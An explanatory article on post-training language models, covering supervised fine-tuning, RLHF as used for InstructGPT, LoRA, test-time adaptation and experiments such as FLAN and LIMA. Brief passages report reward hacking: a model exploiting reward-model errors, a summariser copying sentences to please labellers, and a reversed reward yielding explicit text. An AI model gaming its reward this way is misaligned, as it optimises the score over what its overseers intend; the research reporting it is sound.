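# Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and test-time adaptation: three ways to keep optimising a foundation model after pretraining

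## Why a pretrained model needs further training, and three ways to give it

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and then uses as the starting point for many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, and researchers have built others for medicine, agriculture and robotics. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes such models as "inherently incomplete", meaning they need adapting before they suit a particular application. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a model by training it further on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that people judge to be good. Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes the model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives.

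### What pretraining produces

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

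Pretraining, the first and largest training phase, sets the weights. The network works through an enormous collection of text, and at each position the training program checks how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the resulting error, or loss, for a sequence of T tokens as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

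where w_t is the token at position t. A true next token with a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little the other way:

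$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here θ is the weights and η is the step size. Pretraining repeats this step many times. Nobody has to label the data, because the answers are already in the text.

When pretraining ends, the weight updates stop. Using the model only reads its weights, so they stay the same however many conversations it has. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual life of a language model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID stands for a pinned version that stays constant for as long as the ID exists. Customers who build software on a model have good reason to want it to stay the same.

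Chen and colleagues give three obstacles to pretraining a model again whenever something is missing. New knowledge and new usages keep appearing, so no dataset is ever complete. Privacy rules keep some data out of reach. A full run also costs too much to repeat for every update. Cheaper hardware would help with the cost but would not make the restricted data available.

### Four gaps between the model and its use

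Predicting text is a different task from doing what someone asks. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It replied with more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the original request could easily come from a list of similar ones, but it is useless as an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore call the pretraining objective misaligned with what users want. The pretrained model may well already have the knowledge it needs to answer. OpenAI described its later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that this training used less than 2% of the compute and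 data used in pretraining.

Tasks and domains also differ from the pretraining data. For example, a multilingual model learns a fixed set of languages, but someone may later want to add Galician, Swahili or Urdu. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Kumar, 2025) studies this problem. The original developer has usually not released the pretraining data, and training only on text in the new language causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new.

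A pretrained model also lacks information about events after its training data ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5's data, and the model came out that June. The gap was shorter for its successor, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists with data up to June and a September release. After release, the gap grows for as long as the model is in use. A model can even miss news about its own developer. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 could not know this from its training data, so Anthropic described it in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Willison (2026) reproduced the notice.

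The world changes in more than one way. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates change in space, where a model has to handle new domains, from change in time, where the task stays the same but the facts drift. It also separates two kinds of change in time. Yearly financial filings shift slowly, so a model does best to keep the structure that persists from year to year. A Wikipedia revision replaces one fact, so the model should overwrite that fact and leave related facts alone. An update rule that works for the filings could easily be wrong for the revision.

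Finally, each user and each problem is different. Hernández-Lobato (2026) argues in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that much of what would make a deployed model more useful is in the conversation it is handling, in the facts and corrections the user supplies. A conventional system puts these in the prompt, reads them again on every request and discards them when the request ends. Preferences also vary, and OpenAI conceded that the average labeller's preference is often the wrong target, for instance in text that mainly affects a minority group. The same difficulty arises without a user when a puzzle follows a rule that appears in no training example.

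These gaps overlap in practice. For example, a single question to an accountant's AI assistant in its second year of use can involve a specialised domain, a changed tax code and one client's unusual bookkeeping.

### Three methods of further training

SFT keeps the arithmetic of pretraining and changes the text. The training data are now pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, and Chen and colleagues write the loss over N pairs as

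$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

so each gradient step makes the given answers more probable. In RLHF the model writes its own answers, a reward derived from people's judgments scores them, and the steps make high-scoring answers more probable. TTA has neither demonstrations nor judges to hand. It has to build its signal out of the incoming data, for example by predicting the tokens of the prompt itself, or by sampling several answers and rewarding the one that comes up most often. When it takes gradient steps on an objective of this kind, the usual name is test-time training (TTT).

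| | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training signal | Example answers, token by token | A reward derived from people's judgments or reactions | An objective built from the inputs themselves |
| Who produces the examples | People, or another model | The model writes answers; people judge some of them | Users supply inputs; in some versions the model adds its own answers |
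| When the weights change | Before release | Before release, or between one release and the next | During use |
| How long the change lasts | For the life of that version | For the life of that version | From a single input to a whole stream, depending on the design |
| Gap it mainly addresses | Following instructions; new domains | Following instructions, where good answers are easier to judge than to write | Particular problems; inputs unlike the training data |

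The table has no separate column for changed facts. A developer can write them up as questions and answers and fine-tune the model on those, as *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* did with Wikipedia changes for its fine-tuned models. An easier practice, as in the Opus 5 notice, is to tell the model about the changes in the prompt and wait for the next release.

One row of the table, on who produces the examples, needs more precise terms. Researchers treat a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt:

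$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here y_1 to y_T are the output tokens, and the probability of each depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning off-policy when the training outputs come from a source other than the current model, such as human experts, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. Learning is on-policy when the feedback applies to outputs the current model has just generated. SFT is the standard off-policy case, and RLHF is on-policy when it trains on fresh samples.

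Suppose a model tends to drop a minus sign in the third line of an algebra problem. Expert solutions contain no dropped minus signs, so fine-tuning on them gives the model no practice in what to do after one. In on-policy training, the model makes the error itself and its reward falls. But if the model never reaches a correct solution, on-policy training has no success to reinforce, and a demonstration can supply one. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that off-policy data can introduce behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce, while on-policy data improves behaviour in the situations that the model gets itself into.

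However, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the data, and a single method can use both kinds. Ouyang and colleagues trained their RLHF model on its own fresh answers, but most of the human comparisons used to train the reward model were of answers from earlier, supervised models. TTA methods can also be either. In the survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify TTT-LM, which updates some of its weights on the text it is reading, as off-policy. They classify TTRL, which rewards agreement among the model's own sampled answers, as on-policy.

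### Adaptation that leaves the weights alone

Several other techniques make a model behave differently in use, and people easily confuse them with TTA.

- Test-time compute spends extra sampling, search or reasoning on one answer.
- In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt, and a frozen model follows their pattern, as *FLEX* (2025) describes.
- Retrieval looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.
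- Stored memory saves notes from one session and brings them back in another.

None of these techniques changes the model's weights. Hou and colleagues instead distinguish learning from extra search or sampling by persistence. Search or sampling usually leaves the system as it was once the query ends, whereas learning stores something that affects later behaviour. That test is sensible, but it sorts the techniques differently than a test based on weight changes. A memory file persists without changing the weights. In-Place TTT, one of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, changes the weights but resets them before the next input, so nothing carries over. That paper classes it as context compression, along with a method for condensing long documents. Here, TTA means changing the weights, even temporarily.

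Surveys do not all group post-training methods into the same three categories. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models*, name SFT, reinforcement learning from feedback and test-time compute. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) similarly lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test-time scaling. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, uses five categories, including retrieval, which broadens "post-training" well beyond changes to the weights. Training and test-time compute can also overlap. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026), for example, treats training on one specific problem as a possible use of a test-time compute budget.

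Hou and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a model's weights need to change after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle to general AI, because prompts and long contexts are brittle substitutes for it outside text-heavy work such as programming. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that this is a systems problem, and that with enough context and computation, a combination of models, memory and retrieval could behave just like a system that learns.

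This depends largely on whether written notes can carry a skill. Hou and colleagues describe a failure in which a system condenses its history into a summary, leaves out the reason for a hard-won optimisation, and later undoes the optimisation. According to Hou and colleagues, weights store what a model has learned more stably, but updating them takes more resources, and a person can read and correct a note far more easily than a matrix. These tradeoffs are a reason to use both. The failure doesn't show that Lambert is wrong, since a better summary would also have saved the optimisation.

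### When, where and how

Hou and colleagues classify all these techniques by when the learning happens, where the result is stored and how the update works. Learning can happen in pretraining, in post-training or during use. The result can be stored in the weights or in what they call the harness, which is the memory, tools and instructions around the model. The update can use gradients on off-policy data, gradients on on-policy data, or no gradients.

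Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF and test-time adaptation (TTA) all update the model's weights, whereas prompts and memory files leave them unchanged. SFT does this during post-training with off-policy data, meaning data the model didn't generate itself. This is also the classical setting for continual learning research. RLHF also takes place during post-training, but uses on-policy data, which the model generates itself. TTA updates the weights while the model is in use and can learn from either kind of data.

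A few methods also optimise a model after pretraining but fit none of these three categories. Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model diagnosed a failure and edited the weights responsible by reasoning, without gradients. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 points.

### In what sense any of this is continuous

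The tutorial *Adaptive Reasoning in LLMs*, from the machine learning conference ICML, presents post-training and test-time learning as versions of one loop, in which a model generates reasoning, receives feedback and adapts. The methods do look like a single process when described this generally, but in detail "continuous" optimisation can mean at least three things.

The weakest is a single update after pretraining, and an ordinary SFT run is no more than that. Next come repeated rounds. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* writes these as

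$$\theta_k = \mathcal{U}_k(\theta_{k-1}, \mathcal{D}_k)$$

where round k starts from the previous round's weights and applies an update rule U to new data D. RLHF lends itself to this. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting comparisons and training on them "can be iterated continuously", with each round judging the latest model's answers. But users still meet one frozen checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, after another.

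In the demanding sense, a system learns from an unbroken stream. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets three requirements for this: nobody tells the system which task it is on or when the task changes, nothing resets the system or erases the consequences of its earlier actions, and the system keeps updating throughout use. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. In-Place TTT meets the third because it learns during use, but it fails the second because it resets at every new input. RLHF in rounds carries its weights forward, but it fails the third because the weights do not change between rounds.

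Test-time adaptation (TTA) that keeps its changes comes closest. Hou and colleagues list one such test, the CoTTA protocol, in which a model adapts to a changing stream of inputs using a teacher model's guessed labels. The protocol also tracks how errors accumulate, since wrong guesses become training data for later ones.

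## Supervised fine-tuning: the FLAN and LIMA experiments

SFT normally counts only the answer when it calculates the next-token loss. The training program joins a prompt and its example answer into one text of T tokens and masks the prompt, which means leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

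Here m_t is 1 for an answer token and 0 for a prompt token. The model still takes the prompt as input, and masking only means that it isn't trained to predict what users will ask.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the example answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities in the table are invented, and a single real gradient step would change them much less than the table shows.

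| Answer token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| End of answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 1.54 | | 0.71 |

The probability of writing exactly this answer is the product of the three probabilities, and it rises from 1% to 12%. SFT also teaches the model when to stop. The end marker starts with the largest loss because a purely pretrained model tends to keep writing, as GPT-3 did when it responded to the moon landing request with more requests.

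### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. This takes much more memory than running the model, because the program has to store a gradient for each weight, and common optimisers also store two running averages per weight.

Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in 2021 to reduce this cost. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

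$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many, but the change to W can only combine eight directions. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. A developer can keep one copy of the large model, plus a small pair of matrices for each customer or task.

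### FLAN: instructions for unfamiliar tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether SFT on some tasks helps with other kinds of task in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A labelled film review could become a question about whether the review is positive or negative. Some templates reversed the task and asked the model to write a review. They then trained a 137-billion-weight Google model on this mixture to produce FLAN.

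The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test each cluster, they fine-tuned a model on the others, leaving out any that were too similar. For example, the model they tested on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, was not fine-tuned on any inference or paraphrase datasets. The main tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt gave an instruction but no worked examples.

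FLAN's accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 77.4%, compared with 41.8% for the untuned model and 57.6% for the larger GPT-3. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the instruction wording that had worked best on separate data. The comparison with the untuned model shows the effect of fine-tuning more directly, because the two models differ only in that respect.

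The translation results suggest that the gain came mostly from making the task clear to a model that could already do it. On French-to-English translation, the untuned model scored 7.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. It scored 34.7 with five worked examples in the prompt, and FLAN scored 35.5 with none. Consistent with this, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

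Wei and colleagues also tried training on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, which worked substantially worse. Instruction tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion weights on unseen tasks but made models of 8 billion and below worse, possibly because learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity. That threshold is out of date, as some of the 7- and 8-billion-weight models in later experiments generalise well after SFT.

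### LIMA: a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated how little SFT a strong pretrained model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no RLHF. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit after filtering for quality, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, while the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

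Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis: that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Three further tests fit this idea:

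- Filtering the training answers for quality raised a smaller model's average score by half a point on a six-point scale.
- Increasing the amount of data up to 16-fold, at the same quality, made no noticeable difference.
- Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch. But the test prompts were requests for things like parenting advice and recipes, where tone and layout matter a lot, and a model can please raters on these without gaining any ability. The experiment therefore shows that a little SFT is enough to produce a good assistant style, but not that style is all SFT can teach.

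### Can SFT teach a skill?

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but suggests that reasoning may be less superficial. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on datasets of about 20,000 examples each. For the main dataset, a larger model wrote long reasoning for mathematics problems, and a program kept only solutions with correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME24), programming (LiveCodeBench) and following instructions (IFEval).

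| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

A rise from 14.7% to 66.0% is hard to explain as a change of style. The final solutions were the same in the second and third rows, so nearly all the gain in mathematics came from the reasoning, which includes trying an approach, checking it and backtracking.

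The LIMA hypothesis holds up better for knowledge than for skills, as the arithmetic game shows. The game's examples contain almost no mathematical knowledge beyond the four basic operations, yet they nearly tripled the AIME24 score. The model must have learned most of the necessary mathematics before SFT, which taught it a procedure for using that knowledge. On InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, the same examples only raised the score from 1.7% to 2.3%. The hypothesis has exceptions even for knowledge, since developers can also fine-tune a model on new facts, as with the Wikipedia changes described earlier.

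The reasoning training used 20 times as many examples as LIMA, and far longer ones, and went through them eight times. It also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### What changes inside the model

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on, before and after fine-tuning. Chopra fully fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

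A sparse autoencoder gave a different result. This separate network rewrites activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, many of which a person can interpret. Similarity measured on these features fell to 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference. Some of the features that changed had no obvious connection with the task. For example, features for computer code made up 40% of those Chopra classified in that layer, although the task involved no programming.

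The two measurements conflict less than they seem to. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is enough to switch features on or off. The dictionary was built for the original model, so part of the drop may come from its poorer fit to the fine-tuned one. The 40% is also only four features out of ten. Chopra tested a single small model that already had instruction tuning, so the results are weak evidence about a first round of SFT on a large model. They are still a reason to check unrelated abilities after fine-tuning, and a later section compares how much forgetting different methods cause.

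### Does SFT only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave a long-running dispute its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They started with an 11-billion-weight Llama model that can read text and images, and gave it some initial SFT. They then trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each. A program checked the model's attempts and supplied the reward, so this was RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF.

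One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, where the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". In both cases the prompt stated the new rule. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or used a different city. The figures are percentages.

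| Test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

More SFT made every result worse, and in one case it almost wiped out an ability the model already had. RL improved them all, though its gains on the new card values were small, at 0.48 points with one attempt per hand and 5.99 with ten attempts and feedback from the checker in between. RL also needed the initial SFT. Without it, the checker could not score the model's rambling answers, and every run failed. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) likewise found that RL beat SFT in legal translation, and cites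 similar results for document classification and medical questions.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After ordinary SFT, a Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then built a version that asked for the new names but accepted only the old ones, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the prompt's list of moves because that list had never varied in training.

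Using random words for the moves in each training example fixed this, raising success with unseen names from zero to between 84% and 92%. It didn't help with harder puzzles, but adding written reasoning to the examples did. With both changes, the SFT model solved 40% of puzzles with a larger grid and two boxes, compared with 10% for the RL model. RL still did better in one test, a five-card version of the game with a Llama model, by 37% to 23%.

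This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT model was partly learning behaviour that RL had produced. Varied prompts might also have helped RL, but the main results include no RL run that used them.

Ren and colleagues found that the effects of SFT depend on the length of training. After one pass through their mathematics data, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it was worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, many of the scores dipped, recovered and ended above the starting point. With the number of gradient steps held equal, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME24, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse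 however long it trained. In a side experiment, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning benchmarks, but the two runs used different amounts of computation, and SFT had the benefit of a stronger model's solutions.

Other replies also focus on data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that filtering the training examples narrows the gap in models that handle images. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT generalises as well as RL when given enough data from a suitable source. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions.

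The slogan is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is partly right. In the original experiment, the RL model also trained on a single rule and still improved under the new one, so RL seems to generalise better from narrow data than supervised fine-tuning does. One likely reason is that RL tends to keep a model closer to its starting point, which also matters for forgetting.

### Limits that come from the loss

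Better data can't remove every weakness of SFT, because the loss only measures how well the model matches its examples. If a solution skips steps, the model learns to skip them. Training on the human solutions in the table above, which skipped steps, cut the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. A model can also write better answers while matching examples less closely. As LIMA trained, its loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose while the quality of its own answers improved, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by reading the model's answers.

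SFT also gives the model no signal about its own mistakes, such as the dropped minus sign in the earlier algebra example. This matters more in long answers because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, each token the model chooses changes the situations that follow. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which Murphy (2025) covers under imitation learning in *Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers once it has. The probability of a flawless answer of T tokens is

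$$(1-0.001)^T$$

which is 90% for 100 tokens and 37% for 1,000. The number of bad tokens grows faster than the length, because an early error spoils everything after it. On average about 5 tokens out of 100 would be bad, but about 368 out of 1,000. While errors are still rare, the total grows roughly with the square of the length.

This is a worst case, since models can recover from mistakes. Long reasoning examples that include checking and backtracking show the model how to recover, which may be part of why they work so well. But another model made the mistakes in those examples, and the model being trained may make different ones.

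Finally, no example tells the model that one answer is worse than another. Before the model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, each token j has a raw score z_j, and the gradient of the loss for that position is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = \text{example token}]$$

where p_j is the token's probability and the last term is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. In the question about France, suppose the model gave "The" and "London" a probability of 0.15 each as the first token. "The" could begin a perfectly good answer, such as "The capital is Paris", whereas "London" is wrong. The gradient is 0.15 for both, so SFT pushes their scores down equally hard. To treat them differently, training needs a judgment of answers that the model might give, as well as an answer to copy.

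## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: InstructGPT

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a separate reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and much of the post-training that followed was based on the same procedure.

### From backflips to summaries

The method started with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. One network learned a reward function from these choices, and another learned to maximise the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900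 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training on 5,000 comparisons made its story continuations more cheerful or more descriptive, and labellers preferred them to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summaries went less well, with the model mostly copying whole sentences from the source after 60,000 comparisons. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

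A bug in the same project reversed the reward overnight. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model to write only such text.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, oversaw their labellers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Among the 6.7-billion-weight models, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage of those trained with human feedback over those trained only with supervised learning.

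### The data and the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers asked of GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models and saw a notice that their data might be used for training. Labellers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. The table shows the number of training prompts at each step.

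| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test measured how well they spotted sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

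The labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but OpenAI asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

### From rankings to a reward

The first step was ordinary SFT on the example answers. For the second, the researchers took a 6-billion-weight version of GPT-3 and replaced its last layer, so that it gave a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Its loss compares two answers at a time:

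$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ turns the difference in their scores into the probability that a person prefers y_w. This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

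Suppose two answers score 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

$$\sigma(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

If the labeller prefers the first answer, the loss is 0.31, and a gradient step widens the gap a little. If the labeller prefers the second answer, the loss is 1.31, and the step pushes the scores the other way almost three times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers set the zero point by giving the labellers' own example answers an average score of 0.

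Ranking answers takes less work than comparing each pair separately, because a ranking of four answers gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. In a separate test, reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy when the models had trained on those labellers' data and 69.6% when they had not. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

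The third step trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the SFT model, which serves as the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strongly training penalises that distance. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the model's answers and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. The reward model's scores become unreliable on other kinds of text, and the model being trained can exploit the errors, as the next section describes.

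This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues had already used in 2019:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the sum of the replies' weights, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives one reply with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first weight stays at 0.9. The second becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. Dividing both by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

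| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the SFT probabilities | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| The optimum, 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always give the second reply | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Always giving the better reply adds more KL penalty than reward. With a smaller β, the added reward would exceed the penalty. The formula also multiplies the reference probabilities, so a reply the SFT model would almost never write stays very unlikely unless its reward is extremely large.

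In practice, training only approaches this optimum. In a case where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their model was still well short of it after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and found that both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

### How PPO changes the model

An answer is a series of separate token choices, so the training program can't calculate directly how a small change in the weights would change the reward. Instead, it has to generate answers and use their scores. InstructGPT did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

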